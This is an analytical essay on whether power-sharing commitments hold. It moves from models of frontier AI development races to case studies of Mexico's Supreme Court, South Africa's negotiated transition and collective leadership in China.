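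*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies during the period in which their systems progress from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing the best human scientists. Each company races partly to win a commercial prize and partly because it bears only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. The paper tries to measure how much each motive matters. It assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe under full-speed racing, a figure taken from a published scenario. In the model, that chance falls to 6 percent if a common rule sets every company's pace, to 12 percent if only the contest for the prize is removed, and to 33 percent if the contest remains but each company bears the full danger of its own research.

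On these figures, the contest accounts for about 65 percent of the extra risk, averaging over the order in which Gan removed the two causes. When he started from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the contest's share was 44 percent. These shares depend a good deal on his set-up, because he chose the strength of the contest so that the companies would spend half their computing power on research. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) reached a compatible result for states, finding that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead does more to decide the winner.

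One of Gan's variations nearly tests partial sharing. When he lowered the prize from half to a quarter of what the companies stood to gain, they cut research from 50 percent of their computing power to about 8 percent, and the chance of catastrophe fell from 75 to 49 percent. A deal that took some of the prize from the winner might therefore slow the race considerably, if the companies believed it.

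The two motives can also lead a leader and a laggard to make different choices. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between pausing and racing, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Both pause if they consider a catastrophe bad enough, and both race if they are nearly level and care more about losing. In some cases each will pause only if it trusts the other to do so, and in others the leader pauses while the laggard keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it.

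*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support for this last pattern. Players often chose the faster, unsafe option even when the risk to themselves could reach 90 percent. That risk was individual, so the result is better evidence of how much people want to win than of how they respond to a shared disaster.

In the Forethought model, the laggard is the side most eager to sign a sharing deal, but in Roussel and colleagues' model, where the alternative to racing is a pause, it is the side most tempted to race. A sharing deal guarantees the laggard something, while a pause requires it to give up its remaining chance of winning in return only for safety. Roussel and colleagues also found that both states are willing to pause at a lower level of fear when the winner's advantage is smaller, so a believable promise to share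 the prize would make a pause easier to agree on.

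## Mexico's Supreme Court, 1994 to 2025

We can use a model to work out when rivals would sign a promise to share power, but we need historical evidence to learn whether winners keep one. Mexico provides thirty years of such evidence. In December 1994 the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI), which had dominated the country since 1929, gave the Supreme Court the power to annul laws, including the PRI's own. The party lost its majority in the lower house of Congress in 1997 and the presidency in 2000. The court ruled against presidents from three parties before a new dominant party, Morena, replaced the judges.

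### A court built by a ruling party in decline

*Judicial Independence* (Domingo, 2000) explains that for most of the PRI's rule, the Supreme Court gave the government an appearance of legality and did little to restrain it. Justices had life tenure, but many treated the post as a step towards a better political job, and they stayed about ten years on average. When a citizen persuaded the court that a law was unconstitutional, the law still applied to everyone else.

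President Ernesto Zedillo proposed the reform in his first month in office. It removed every sitting justice, cut the court from 26 seats to 11, and replaced life tenure with staggered 15-year terms. For each vacancy, the president would name three candidates and the Senate would choose one by a two-thirds vote. If the Senate rejected two lists in a row, the president would choose the justice. The reform also let one public body sue another before the court for exceeding its powers, so a city could sue a state or the federal government. And a third of the members of a legislature could ask the court to annul a law that the legislature had just passed. In both kinds of case, at least eight justices had to agree before the court could annul a law for everyone.

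Finkel's *Judicial Reform as Insurance Policy* (2005) argues that the PRI was protecting itself against future losses. The party had used power arbitrarily for decades and had reason to fear that a successor would do the same. The table shows how each feature would help the party if it became a minority, and what the party gave up while it still governed.

| Feature | Value to a future minority | Cost to the PRI in power |
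|---|---|---|
| Eleven justices on staggered terms, normally confirmed by two-thirds of the Senate | No later president could replace the whole court at once, and a large enough minority in the Senate could reject two lists of candidates before the president chose alone | Less control over justices' careers, though the PRI had enough senators to confirm the first eleven alone |
| Petitions by a third of legislators | A losing party could challenge the majority's new laws | Opposition legislators could challenge the PRI's laws immediately |
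| Lawsuits between public bodies | A party could defend the offices it still held | Opposition mayors and governors could sue the federal government |
| Eight votes needed to annul | A hostile president who appointed seven justices still could not use the court to annul laws in states the minority governed | None. Four friendly justices could save a law, which made the other features cheaper |

Zedillo originally wanted to require the signatures of 45 percent of a legislature. The PRI had won 300 of the 500 seats in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, so all the other parties together were 25 signatures short, and only the PRI could have used the procedure there. But amending the constitution takes two-thirds of each chamber, so the PRI needed votes from other parties. In return for its votes, the conservative National Action Party (PAN) got the threshold lowered to a third, or 167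 deputies, which the opposition could reach by acting together. A PAN member also became attorney general. The Chamber approved the reform by 381 votes to 66, over the objections of the left-wing Party of the Democratic Revolution (PRD), which thought it too weak.

The PAN's amendment later helped the PRI. After the 2000 election the PRI held about 42 percent of the Chamber, so Zedillo's original threshold would have kept his own party from petitioning alone.

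The PRI also limited the court's power over it in other ways. Legislators had only 30 days to challenge a new law, so they could not challenge anything the party had passed in previous decades. They could not challenge electoral laws at all until another reform in 1996. In lawsuits between levels of government, a ruling annulled an act for everyone only if the higher level had sued the lower. The PRI's federal government could therefore have an opposition state's act annulled for everyone, while a city that won against the federal government got relief only for itself.

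The first justices were due to retire in 2003 and the next in 2006, so Zedillo's appointees would hold at least nine seats for almost all of the next presidential term. That was enough to annul laws without the vote of any justice the new president had chosen.

### Insurance or legitimacy

Finkel's evidence that the PRI feared defeat comes mainly from elections. The party's share of the presidential vote fell from 93.6 percent in 1976, when the PAN fielded no candidate, to 48.7 percent in August 1994. The PAN had begun to win governorships, and its chairman said it would aim for a majority in Congress in 1997 and the presidency in 2000. Zedillo's wing of the PRI accepted that the party might lose. The sitting justices had drafted a reform with much broader powers, but Zedillo chose one that covered the places where his party was losing ground.

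In *Judicial Reform in Mexico*, Inclán Oseguera (2009) argued instead that the reformers needed to legitimise their rule because political competition was growing and the Supreme Court was discredited. In 1994 an armed uprising began in Chiapas, and assassins killed the PRI's first presidential candidate, Luis Donaldo Colosio, and another senior PRI politician. Zedillo, who replaced Colosio, outlined a judicial reform during the campaign, when the party wanted to show voters that it could change. A respected court could also settle disputes with opposition mayors and governors that the president would otherwise have to handle.

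Cortez Salinas and Salazar Rebolledo (2019), in *La construcción de la independencia y del poder de la Suprema Corte*, reject both explanations. They note that the PRI had just won the presidency by a wide margin, and argue that scholars who describe it as facing defeat are reading the results of the 1997 and 2000 elections back into 1994. They also doubt that promises about a court with such a long history of submission could have won the party much legitimacy, since the press treated the dismissal of the justices as more of the same. In their view, Zedillo used his bargaining strength to fill the court with sympathetic judges and to win approval abroad, where Mexico wanted trade and finance.

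Their objection to Finkel is weaker than it looks, because insuring against even an unlikely defeat can be worthwhile if it means giving up little power. But this also makes the insurance explanation hard to refute, since its defenders can read a strong court as a sign that rulers feared defeat and a weak one as a sign that they wanted to give up as little power as possible. The choice of sympathetic judges fits both this explanation and Hirschl's account, in which elites entrench their preferences before they lose control, so it doesn't settle the matter.

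The timing of a reform can sometimes show whether a party wanted legitimacy or insurance against losing power. A party seeking legitimacy gains most by acting while the public is watching, whereas one seeking insurance will put off limiting its own power until defeat is close. In *Judicial Reform in Argentina in the 1990s* (2004), Finkel found that the ruling Peronists wrote stronger courts into the constitution in 1994 but did not pass the laws needed to put the changes into effect until they expected to lose power. That delay is good evidence that they wanted insurance. Mexico adopted and implemented its reform at almost the same time, so there is no similar delay to examine.

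The design of the Mexican reform somewhat supports Finkel's explanation. A government that wanted to impress the public might have let ordinary citizens ask the court to annul laws, as Hungary did. Mexico gave that right to legislators and the attorney general, which would be useful to a party out of office but meant little to most voters.

The private discussions of Zedillo's advisers in late 1994 would be better evidence, if the advisers estimated the odds of losing in 1997 or 2000 or studied polls about trust in the courts. Finkel infers the party's fears largely from election results and what politicians said at the time. Cortez Salinas and Salazar Rebolledo use the published debates in Congress, where a ruling party was unlikely to say that it expected to lose.

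Comparisons between Mexico's states count against a simple insurance explanation. *Political Competition and Judicial Integrity* found that competition alone poorly predicted whether states adopted reforms to protect their courts from politicians. Matthew Ingram studied judicial budgets in 31 states from 1993 to 2009 and found that more competition had mixed effects once it passed a minimum level, while politicians' ideology, especially on the left, helped explain higher spending. A budget is a rough measure of a court's power, but these results suggest fear of losing was at most one of several reasons to strengthen courts.

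### Presidents who could not change the court

The court meant to insure the PRI against losing power began ruling against the party while it still held the presidency. In 1998 PRI legislators in the state of Quintana Roo expected to win less than 40 percent of the vote, so they passed a law that would give a majority of seats to whichever party came first. PRD legislators petitioned the Supreme Court, and all eleven justices, all Zedillo appointees, voted to annul the law. In August 2000 the justices unanimously ordered Zedillo to give Congress secret banking records that might show illegal financing of PRI campaigns, including his own. He complied, but his party had lost the presidency the month before, so he had little power left to resist. The PRI governor of Yucatán, however, defied another of the court's rulings for nearly a month.

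The next president, Vicente Fox of the PAN, lost important cases early in his term. In 2001 the mayor of Mexico City, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, challenged Fox's decree on daylight saving time. The court ruled that the mayor could not set the clocks, and then that the president could not either, because the power belonged to Congress. In 2002 PRI and PRD legislators challenged a decree that would have let private companies sell more electricity to the state. The justices ruled against Fox by eight votes to three, the minimum required. The PRI had used the court to stop one of Fox's main policies within a year and a half of leaving the presidency.

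Ríos-Figueroa (2007), in *Fragmentation of Power and the Emergence of an Effective Judiciary in Mexico*, argued that legal independence was not enough to produce rulings like these. Judges also need some assurance that politicians will not punish them, and they get it when no party controls enough of the government to retaliate. He found that the court became more likely to rule against the PRI after the party lost its majority in the Chamber in 1997, and more likely still after it lost the presidency. The 1994 rules stayed largely the same throughout, so the shift in the balance of power explains the court's behaviour better than the rules do.

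López Obrador's own presidency, which began in 2018, is an even closer comparison. He regularly attacked the judges as corrupt and elitist. He tried to overhaul the electoral system by constitutional amendment, but his party, Morena, could not reach two-thirds in Congress. It instead passed ordinary laws, known as Plan B, that cut the budget of the independent electoral institute, among other changes. The Supreme Court annulled the whole package in 2023, restoring the powers the institute had lost, as Mexico News Daily reported. López Obrador openly wanted to break the court's power, but he had to accept its rulings because he lacked the votes to change the court.

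### The supermajority of 2024

In February 2024 López Obrador proposed that voters elect every judge in the country. Four months later his ally Claudia Sheinbaum won the presidency with nearly 60 percent of the vote, and Morena and its partners won 364 of the 500 seats in the Chamber of Deputies with just over half of the congressional vote. On 4 September the new deputies approved the reform by 359 votes to 135 (Cortes Fernandez, Ore and Siniawski, 2024, *Mexican lower house approves controversial judicial reform*).

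The vote was closer in the Senate, where Morena and its allies were one vote short of two-thirds (Mares, 2024, *Senators Greenlight Judicial Reform*). Then Miguel Ángel Yunes, a PAN senator, announced he would support the reform, and it passed by 86 votes to 41 (Inquirer, 2024). Most state legislatures ratified it within days, and it became part of the constitution on 15 September, two weeks after the new Congress met.

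The reform covered about 5,800 federal and state judges (Driscoll, Nelson and Ríos-Figueroa, *Mexico's Judicial Elections and the Politics of Reform*, 2025). Voters would replace half of them in 2025 and the rest in 2027. The reform also cut the Supreme Court to nine justices, abolished the council that had managed judges' careers since the 1994 reform, and created an elected tribunal that could discipline and remove judges. A second amendment a few weeks later barred the courts from reviewing constitutional changes.

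Opposition parties still asked the Supreme Court to annul parts of the reform. In November 2024 seven of the eleven justices were ready to do so, but the challenge failed because it needed eight votes. The PRI had written this supermajority rule to protect its own laws, and the rule helped another party abolish the court that the PRI had created.

According to the Wilson Center's *Justice Denied*, supporters of the reform believed that the Supreme Court had used its rulings to protect established private interests in politics, the media and energy, and that elections would make judges accountable. In a 2017 government survey, 71 percent of respondents thought corruption among judges was very frequent. Driscoll and colleagues reply that people often confused judges with police and prosecutors, whom the reform did not affect.

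The first judicial elections, on 1 June 2025, gave the governing party, Morena, a large advantage. A committee from each branch of government was supposed to screen the candidates, but Morena controlled the executive and legislative committees, and the Senate took over the judicial committee's work after most of its members resigned. For the federal posts alone, 3,423 candidates ran for 881 positions, without party labels. International IDEA's *First judicial elections take place, but voter turnout is low* (2025) put turnout at about 13 percent, compared with 61 percent in the presidential election a year earlier. An opposition boycott accounted for part of the gap.

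Observers from the Organization of American States found that all nine winners of Supreme Court seats had appeared on printed or digital cheat sheets that told people how to vote, according to The Week's *Election observers at the OAS voice serious concerns about Mexico's contentious judicial* (2025). Driscoll and colleagues say that members of the governing coalition distributed such lists widely. Only three of the eleven sitting justices chose to run, and all three won. López Obrador had appointed them, according to AS/COA (2025). Of the federal judges elected that day, 49 percent had never worked in the federal judiciary in any role.

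El Imparcial's *A casi un año de su entrada en vigor, un juez federal* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Jalisco declared the reform unconstitutional in August 2026. But by then the new Supreme Court had been sitting for almost a year.

### Why the limit lasted until it didn't

For thirty years no party could amend the constitution alone. Presidents who disliked the court's rulings could ignore them, with some political damage to themselves, or try to persuade their rivals to weaken a court those rivals might soon need. Once Morena and its allies had two-thirds of both chambers, they no longer needed their rivals' agreement, and the arrangement ended two weeks later.

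The 1994 protections also shared a weakness. A party or group of parties with more than a third of a chamber could block a constitutional amendment, and one with at least a third could petition the court against an ordinary law. Opponents who fell below a third therefore lost both protections. In the 2024 Chamber, all the opposition parties together had 136 seats, 31 too few to petition. The PRI itself had fewer than 40. The protections had insured it against ordinary defeats, such as losing the presidency to Fox, but not against a rival strong enough to rewrite them.

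An AI developer with a decisive strategic advantage would be in Morena's position in 2024, not Fox's in 2001. The Mexican case suggests that if the winner can change the rules alone, a power-sharing commitment that depends on those rules will hold only while the race is undecided.

Hungary reached the same point sooner. Between 1994 and 1998 a coalition of socialists and liberals held 72 percent of the seats in its single-chamber parliament, but neither party could amend the constitution without the other, and they left the Constitutional Court's powers largely intact. They also added a rule that parliament needed a four-fifths vote to set the procedure for writing a new constitution. In 2010 Fidesz and its small Christian Democratic ally won 68 percent of the seats on a joint list and repealed that rule with an ordinary two-thirds amendment. They restricted the court's jurisdiction, added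 judges, ended the opposition's say in nominations, and abolished the rule that let any citizen challenge a law. Fidesz kept most of the sitting judges and took about three years to outnumber them with new appointees, while Morena removed the whole Supreme Court in one year.

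## South Africa's negotiated transition, 1993 to 1996

Mexico's ruling party strengthened its Supreme Court without knowing whether or when it would lose power, but South Africa's National Party knew it would lose the first election open to everyone. The National Party had governed since 1948 and built apartheid, the system of racial separation that denied the Black majority the vote. The likely winner was the African National Congress (ANC), the liberation movement led by Nelson Mandela, which the government had banned from 1960 to 1990. The National Party could not tell how heavily it would lose or what the ANC would do with its majority.

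Constitutional limits would protect the National Party while barely restricting it, because they would take effect on the day of the election that removed it. Nearly all of the restrictions would fall on the ANC. Fear of losing easily explains why the National Party wanted a bill of rights and a strong court, but it doesn't explain why the ANC agreed to them or why it kept to them in office.

### Slovo's proposal

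Talks began in 1990 and nearly failed over who would write the constitution. The ANC wanted an elected assembly to write it. Britain's Anti-Apartheid Movement, whose papers are in the AAM Archives, accused the National Party of seeking a white veto through a powerful second chamber, entrenched regional governments and a long transition. In May 1992 the two sides could not agree on the majority the assembly would need to approve a constitution. The ANC withdrew a compromise it had offered and began a campaign of mass protest, according to South African History Online.

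That October Joe Slovo proposed a compromise, a "sunset clause" that would make power-sharing compulsory for a fixed period after the country adopted a new constitution. Slovo chaired the South African Communist Party, the ANC's ally, and had been chief of staff of the ANC's armed wing, so few people could accuse him of being soft on the government. In *ANC radical softens his line* (Carlin, 1992), he said three to five years might be enough. He also wanted to accept an amnesty and to guarantee the jobs and pensions of civil servants, soldiers and police officers.

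Slovo called his motive "purely selfish". He argued that even with 70 percent of the vote, the ANC would win office without controlling the state, because the same people would still run the army, the police and the ministries the day after the election. He thought most of them cared more about their pensions than about politics. The ANC also had no civil service of its own to replace them, as We the People SA's *The story of the Sunset Clause* notes, so it needed their cooperation.

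Pallo Jordan, another ANC leader, objected that the movement would be "building its own funeral pyre" if it left hostile soldiers and officials in their posts. In a reply reprinted in Dixon's *Winning democracy in South Africa* (1992), Slovo said he had ruled out both permanent power-sharing and a minority veto. He also thought it risky to wait for a complete surrender, because nobody could promise that the ANC would be stronger in two years and its supporters were getting poorer in the meantime.

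The ANC's leadership largely agreed with Slovo in November. The ANC's *Negotiations* (1992) set out three options: return to armed struggle, drag out the talks until the government gave in, or settle quickly and use each stage of the transition to gain strength. The ANC rejected the first because it could not defeat the state militarily, and the second because delay would hurt its supporters and give the government time to entrench itself. It was prepared to share power even after a final constitution was adopted, provided the losing parties could not paralyse the new government.

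The same document describes a National Party that was losing the loyalty of officials and parts of the security forces, although it still commanded the army and had powerful business support. The assessment was partisan, but if it was roughly right, the party had the same reason to settle early as the laggard in Forethought's model. It could demand more in 1993 than it could expect to get later.

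### The interim constitution

In November 1993 the parties agreed to a transition in two stages. The interim constitution of the Republic of South Africa (1993) would take effect on 27 April 1994, and an elected parliament would then write the final one, as the ANC wanted. The National Party also got a say in the result, because the parliament would have to follow 34 constitutional principles that the negotiators had settled in advance.

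Until the final constitution was in place, the losing parties would also have a share of the government. Any party with at least 80 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly could name a deputy president, and if fewer than two parties reached 80, the two largest would each name one. A party with at least 20 seats could claim ministries in proportion to its size. Party leaders chose their own ministers, but the president made the final decision on which ministries each party received. The cabinet was supposed to seek consensus, though no minority party had a veto.

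The principles covered the losing parties' long-term needs. They required a bill of rights that courts could enforce, independent judges, proportional representation and special majorities for constitutional amendments. The provinces' powers could not be "substantially less" than under the interim constitution, and public servants were entitled to a fair pension. One principle extended the shared cabinet until 30 April 1999, which made Slovo's time limit law.

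A final constitution needed the votes of two-thirds of the Constitutional Assembly, which was both houses of parliament sitting together. If no text got that many votes, a simple majority could put one to a referendum, where it needed 60 percent. If the referendum failed, voters would elect a new assembly, which could adopt a constitution with 60 percent. A popular party could therefore hope to get around a blocking minority eventually. But no text could take effect until a new Constitutional Court had certified that every provision complied with the principles. The interim constitution also prohibited any amendment to the principles or to the certification requirement.

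So much depended on the court that a late dispute over its judges almost ended the talks. Klug explains in *South Africa's Constitutional Court* that the government had wanted a special chamber of the existing appeal court to hear constitutional cases. It settled for a separate court of eleven judges, each serving a single seven-year term. The new president would choose the head of the court, four judges from the existing bench, and six more from a list compiled by a commission on which lawyers outnumbered other members two to one.

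### The 1994 election and the certification judgments

In the April 1994 election, the three largest parties won 377 of the 400 seats, and no other party reached 20. The formula for allocating ministries divided those 377 seats by 28, one more than the number of ministries, so each party received about one ministry for every 13.5 seats it held.

| Party | Share of vote | Seats | Ministries due | Deputy president |
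|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANC | 62.6% | 252 | 18 | Thabo Mbeki |
| National Party | 20.4% | 82 | 6 | F. W. de Klerk |
| Inkatha Freedom Party | 10.5% | 43 | 3 | None |

The National Party cleared the threshold for a deputy president by two seats, although it would have been entitled to one anyway as the second-largest party.

The ANC held 312 of the 490 seats in the Constitutional Assembly, 15 fewer than it needed to adopt a constitution alone. It could seek those votes from several parties, so the National Party could not block a text by itself. The ANC could also have risked a referendum, since it had just won more than 60 percent of the vote. The certification requirement therefore protected the losing parties better than their seats did.

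The assembly adopted a text on 8 May 1996 with the support of about 86 percent of its members. The National Party voted for it and then opposed its certification, along with four other parties and 84 private objectors. On 6 September the court unanimously refused to certify the text.

The judges found that the assembly had made the constitution too easy to amend and had not properly entrenched the bill of rights. They also objected that it had shielded two statutes from review, one of them a labour law that the ANC's trade-union allies wanted to protect. They found that it had left out individual employers' right to bargain collectively and had done too little to protect the independence of the auditor-general and other oversight bodies. But they rejected objections to the property clause from farmers' and business groups.

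The court's most difficult decision concerned the provinces, where parties that had lost nationally could still govern. The National Party had won the Western Cape, and Inkatha had won KwaZulu-Natal. The court compared each provincial power in the two constitutions and found that the provinces had lost some power over policing, education, local government and traditional leadership. It considered these losses substantial only when combined with new rules that favoured national laws over conflicting provincial ones.

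The court's refusal could have reopened the whole settlement. Klug reports that the major parties rejected any attempt to use it that way, and the assembly addressed only the problems the court had listed. It passed an amended text on 11 October, which the Constitutional Court approved on 4 December in *Certification of the Amended Text of the Constitution* (1996). Provincial powers were still weaker than under the interim constitution, but no longer substantially so. Some parties tried to raise points that the court had already decided, and the judges warned that they faced a "formidable task".

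### Why the shared cabinet ended and the court lasted

The constitutional principles guaranteed the National Party a place in the cabinet until 1999, but the party left voluntarily. De Klerk announced its withdrawal on 9 May 1996, the day after the assembly adopted the final text of the new constitution. He complained that the party's influence was declining and that the constitution did not provide for power-sharing after 1999. The ANC held two-thirds of the ministries and could outvote the National Party on everything, while the National Party shared the blame for the results. It left to become a proper opposition, but won only 7 percent of the vote in 1999.

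By 1996 the ANC had less need of the National Party. In 1992 it had worried that soldiers and officials might sabotage a new government, but the settlement protected their jobs and pensions whether or not the National Party was in the cabinet. Mandela had also been commander-in-chief for two years. By securing the cooperation of soldiers and officials, Slovo's plan probably made it easier for the ANC to govern without the National Party.

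Inkatha stayed in the cabinet until 2004, five years after the guarantee expired. Fighting between its supporters and the ANC's had killed thousands of people in KwaZulu-Natal. The ANC wanted to keep the peace there, and Inkatha could still cause serious trouble, so the ANC kept sharing power with it.

At the certification stage, the court had a legal veto, so the final constitution would have had no legal force if the ANC had ignored the court. The ANC also lost little by obeying, since the assembly needed only five weeks to correct the text and the party kept most of what it wanted.

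A better test came after the 2004 election, when the ANC held 279 of the 400 seats and led the government of every province. It could have amended almost any part of the constitution, including the rules for appointing judges. Fidesz and Morena used similar majorities to take control of their countries' highest courts, but the ANC left the Constitutional Court largely alone. In 2005 the government published a bill that would have given the justice minister authority over court administration, then shelved it after judges and lawyers objected. ANC politicians criticised judges who overturned their policies, but Roux observes in *Principle and pragmatism on the SACC* that they had not threatened to close the court.

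The law alone cannot explain this restraint, because the ANC had the votes to change the law. Klug's account suggests that the court's early record helped. The court ruled against the government in about 40 percent of cases in its first decade, but most of the laws it struck down at first dated from apartheid, and the ANC was glad to be rid of them. When the court first reversed one of Mandela's own decisions, he thanked it publicly. By the time it began to overturn the new government's policies, it had enough support at home and abroad that attacking it would have hurt the government politically. The court was also more cautious in disputes between the national government and the provinces, where a bold ruling might have shifted power to the ANC's rivals.

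Investment probably mattered too. The ANC needed it from foreign companies and from white South Africans, who still owned most of the economy. Investors had good reason to care about property rights and independent judges, but much less reason to care whether the National Party ran a few ministries. Foreign governments had used sanctions to push for a settlement, but they had no formal role in enforcing it.

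The court remained independent in later, higher-stakes cases. In 2016 it ruled that President Jacob Zuma had failed to uphold the constitution by not repaying public money spent on his home, and he paid. In 2024 it barred him from standing for parliament because of an earlier prison sentence for contempt of court (Politicsweb, *IEC vs Zuma*, 2024). The first ruling went against the ANC's own leader, but the second did not hurt the ANC because Zuma was by then campaigning for a rival party.

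### Insurance, entrenchment or stalemate

Ran Hirschl cites South Africa as an example of elites who empower judges as they lose their own power. The timing supports him. National Party governments had rejected judicial review for decades, and the justice minister asked a commission to study a bill of rights only in 1986, when apartheid was in crisis. The government also tried to keep constitutional cases in the old appeal court, which looks like entrenchment.

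The government lost that argument. Mandela chose Arthur Chaskalson, who had helped defend him at the trial where he was sentenced to life in prison, to lead the new court. Judges with that background might protect white South Africans' rights but were unlikely to protect white dominance. The ANC had also proposed its own bill of rights in 1988. The final constitution protected property, as the old elite wanted, alongside the rights to housing and health care that mattered most to the ANC's supporters. Ginsburg and Dixon (2013) call these social and economic rights "insurance swaps", a term that fits a deal giving both sides some protection.

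The military stalemate better explains why the parties settled when they did. Slovo told Daniels (1992) that the government could not go on governing as before and that the ANC was not strong enough to seize power. But a stalemate could also have led to partition or a longer war, so it doesn't explain the terms of the settlement. Nor does it explain why the ANC obeyed the court long after taking command of the army.

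Many of the terms can be explained as insurance. The National Party did not know whether the ANC would win two-thirds of the seats, so it asked for principles that even a two-thirds majority could not change. But it was the ANC that accepted limits on its future power, in return for a peaceful handover. This is closer to Landes and Posner's pre-commitment theory, in which a strong court reassures the weaker partners.

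The ANC had reason to make concessions because winning the election gave it little control over the army, the civil service and the economy. It needed the losers' cooperation for years, which gave the court time to win support. A state or company with a decisive strategic advantage might not need its rivals' cooperation, especially if its AI could do the work of the soldiers and officials whom Slovo wanted to avoid alienating.

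## Collective leadership in China, 1982 to 2018

Unlike South Africa's ANC, which tolerated a court it had the votes to weaken, the leaders of the Chinese Communist Party shared power for about three decades with no independent court above them. They relied on a few written rules, a larger set of customs, and the possibility that enough of them could join together to remove a leader who took too much power. Xi Jinping became party leader in 2012 and broke several of the customs within five years. In 2018 the legislature repealed the best-known written rule for him.

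### Survivors of Mao

Mao Zedong ruled China from 1949 until his death in 1976. In his last decade he launched the Cultural Revolution, a campaign against supposed enemies inside the Communist Party in which many senior officials lost their posts, their freedom or their lives. Deng Xiaoping, who became the country's most powerful leader in 1978, spent part of the Cultural Revolution in exile in the provincial city of Nanchang. Fewsmith (2021) writes in *Balances, Norms and Institutions* that Deng had a great deal of time there to think about how a successful revolution had gone so wrong.

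In *On the Reform of the System of Party and State Leadership*, Deng (1980) warned that concentrating power in a few hands led to "arbitrary rule by individuals". He listed life tenure among the party's main problems and urged ageing leaders to find successors while they still could. He also told an Italian journalist that it was "feudal" for a leader to pick his own successor, as Mao had picked Hua Guofeng.

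The 1982 constitution (English text from the USC US-China Institute) limited the president, the premier and the head of the legislature's standing committee to two consecutive five-year terms. But the Communist Party controlled both the legislature, the National People's Congress, which could amend the constitution by a two-thirds vote, and the standing committee, which had the power to interpret it.

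The limit also did not cover the most powerful posts. The president is head of state and receives foreign leaders, but real power lies with the general secretary, who leads the party, and the chair of the Central Military Commission, who commands the army. As Czin points out in *Burying Deng* (2025), no written rule has ever limited how long one person can hold either post.

Customs filled some of the gap. The biggest decisions went to the Politburo Standing Committee, which usually had seven members. The two general secretaries before Xi were merely "first among equals" in this group, according to Brookings' *Chinese Politics in the Xi Jinping Era* (2016). The retirement age for members of the wider Politburo, about 25 people, was 70 from 1997 and 68 from 2002. Leaders publicly prepared a successor by making him vice-president and a vice-chair of the military commission. By an apparently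 unwritten understanding, they also refrained from prosecuting current or former members of the Standing Committee or the commission for corruption.

Deng and his colleagues wanted to guard against another Mao, but the limits they set mainly constrained their successors. Deng was 78 when the 1982 constitution took effect and never held the presidency or the post of general secretary. His influence came from his standing among the veterans and the army, which term limits did not affect. The Wilson Center notes that four men held the top party post while Deng dominated politics, and that only the last, Jiang Zemin, finished his term.

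### The threat of removal

A dictator can seldom govern alone, so he promises his allies a share of offices, money and influence. Magaloni (2008) argues in *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* that allies who cannot trust this promise have reason to plot against him. He too would therefore gain from being believed. But no court can solve this commitment problem, because a court strong enough to hold him to the deal would also check the power that he and his allies want to monopolise.

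Boix and Svolik (2009), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, argue that the threat of rebellion makes a ruler keep an agreement to share power. In their model, governing requires a coalition that holds a fixed majority of the country's total power. The ruler has some share of that power himself and recruits just enough allies to reach the majority. He can be replaced only if some of those allies join the people he left out. The table shows how many allies must switch sides if governing requires 60 percent of total power.

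| Ruler's own share of power | Allies' share | Share left out | Proportion of allies who must defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 20% | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| 30% | 30% | 40% | 67% |
| 40% | 20% | 40% | 100% |

Above 40 percent, nobody can form a government without the ruler, even though he still cannot govern alone.

An ally who joins a failed rebellion faces punishment, so each wants to be fairly sure that enough others will join. Suppose an ally now receives 10 and would lose 20 for backing a failed rebellion. In the model, a challenger must offer him more than 15 if half the allies have to defect, more than 20 if two-thirds do, and more than 30 if all of them do. A ruler who gains power therefore becomes harder to remove, even if his allies don't like him any better.

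Allies also need to know when the ruler is cheating. Dictatorships are secretive, and a ruler who gives his allies less than he promised can blame a bad year. Regular meetings with fixed members and agendas help them check. How much the meetings help depends on whether the allies could still remove him. Suppose four years in five are good and the allies are due 40 percent of the benefits in a good year. If a rebellion would succeed half the time, the ruler keeps his promise as long as he values next year at least 63 percent as much as this year with regular meetings, or 67 percent without them. If the rebels' chance drops to 10 percent, the thresholds rise to 89 percent with meetings and 91 percent without. In this example, the balance of power matters far more than the meetings.

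The Soviet Politburo followed the same pattern. It worked as a collective body until the purges of 1936 to 1938 made Stalin too strong to remove. He left its formal rules nearly unchanged but made the main decisions with a few people he chose. As his health failed and he spent more time away from Moscow, the other members met without him about 40 times a year between 1950 and 1952, and they set up committees, agendas and clear membership rules.

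Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* distinguishes contested dictatorships, where allies can still deter a power grab by threatening a coup, from established ones, where the ruler has gathered too much power for the threat to work. Meng, Paine and Powell (2022), in *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, add that a ruler who hands out jobs and money is not sharing power unless others can also punish him for breaking the deal. Where institutions are weak, that usually means they can use force, which is risky for the ruler because people who can defend their share can also overthrow him. In earlier work, Anne Meng assumes that rulers are most vulnerable early in their tenure. If so, allies who want to restrain a ruler should act then.

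### Jiang, Hu and the handovers of 2002 and 2012

Hu Jintao succeeded Jiang as general secretary in 2002, in the most orderly transfer of power the People's Republic had seen. Deng had chosen Hu ten years earlier, though Jiang would probably have preferred his own aide, Zeng Qinghong. In 1997 Jiang introduced the age limit of 70, which pushed a rival, Qiao Shi, out of the Politburo. Qiao then told senior party members that Deng had picked Hu and that the Standing Committee had agreed. Once they all knew, Jiang could hardly go back on the decision. Even so, the political scientist Andrew Nathan took the transfer as evidence that the party had become governed by rules.

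Jiang gave up less power than he appeared to. He enlarged the Standing Committee from seven members to nine, which let him add two more protégés. He also kept the chair of the military commission until 2004 and promoted two generals, Xu Caihou and Guo Boxiong, to be its vice-chairs. In ten years as general secretary, Hu never managed to put his own followers in those posts.

The best evidence that leaders shared power comes from promotions. Ma (2015), in *Term Limits and Authoritarian Power Sharing*, studied the careers of the party elite from 1982 to 2012. Sitting leaders were about as likely to get their associates promoted as their predecessors and expected successors were, especially after 2002. Ma attributes this to the system of term limits. But after 2002 Hu also faced a predecessor with a strong hold on the army, and an even balance of power would produce much the same pattern with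 or without a term limit.

The arrangement also made the country harder to govern. Standing Committee members guarded their own areas and stalled many of Hu's reforms. Corruption spread, and Czin suggests that it kept the peace among the leaders for a while, since any leader who exposed a rival risked being exposed himself. An editor at the party's training school wrote that Hu's decade had made no progress, or had perhaps lost ground.

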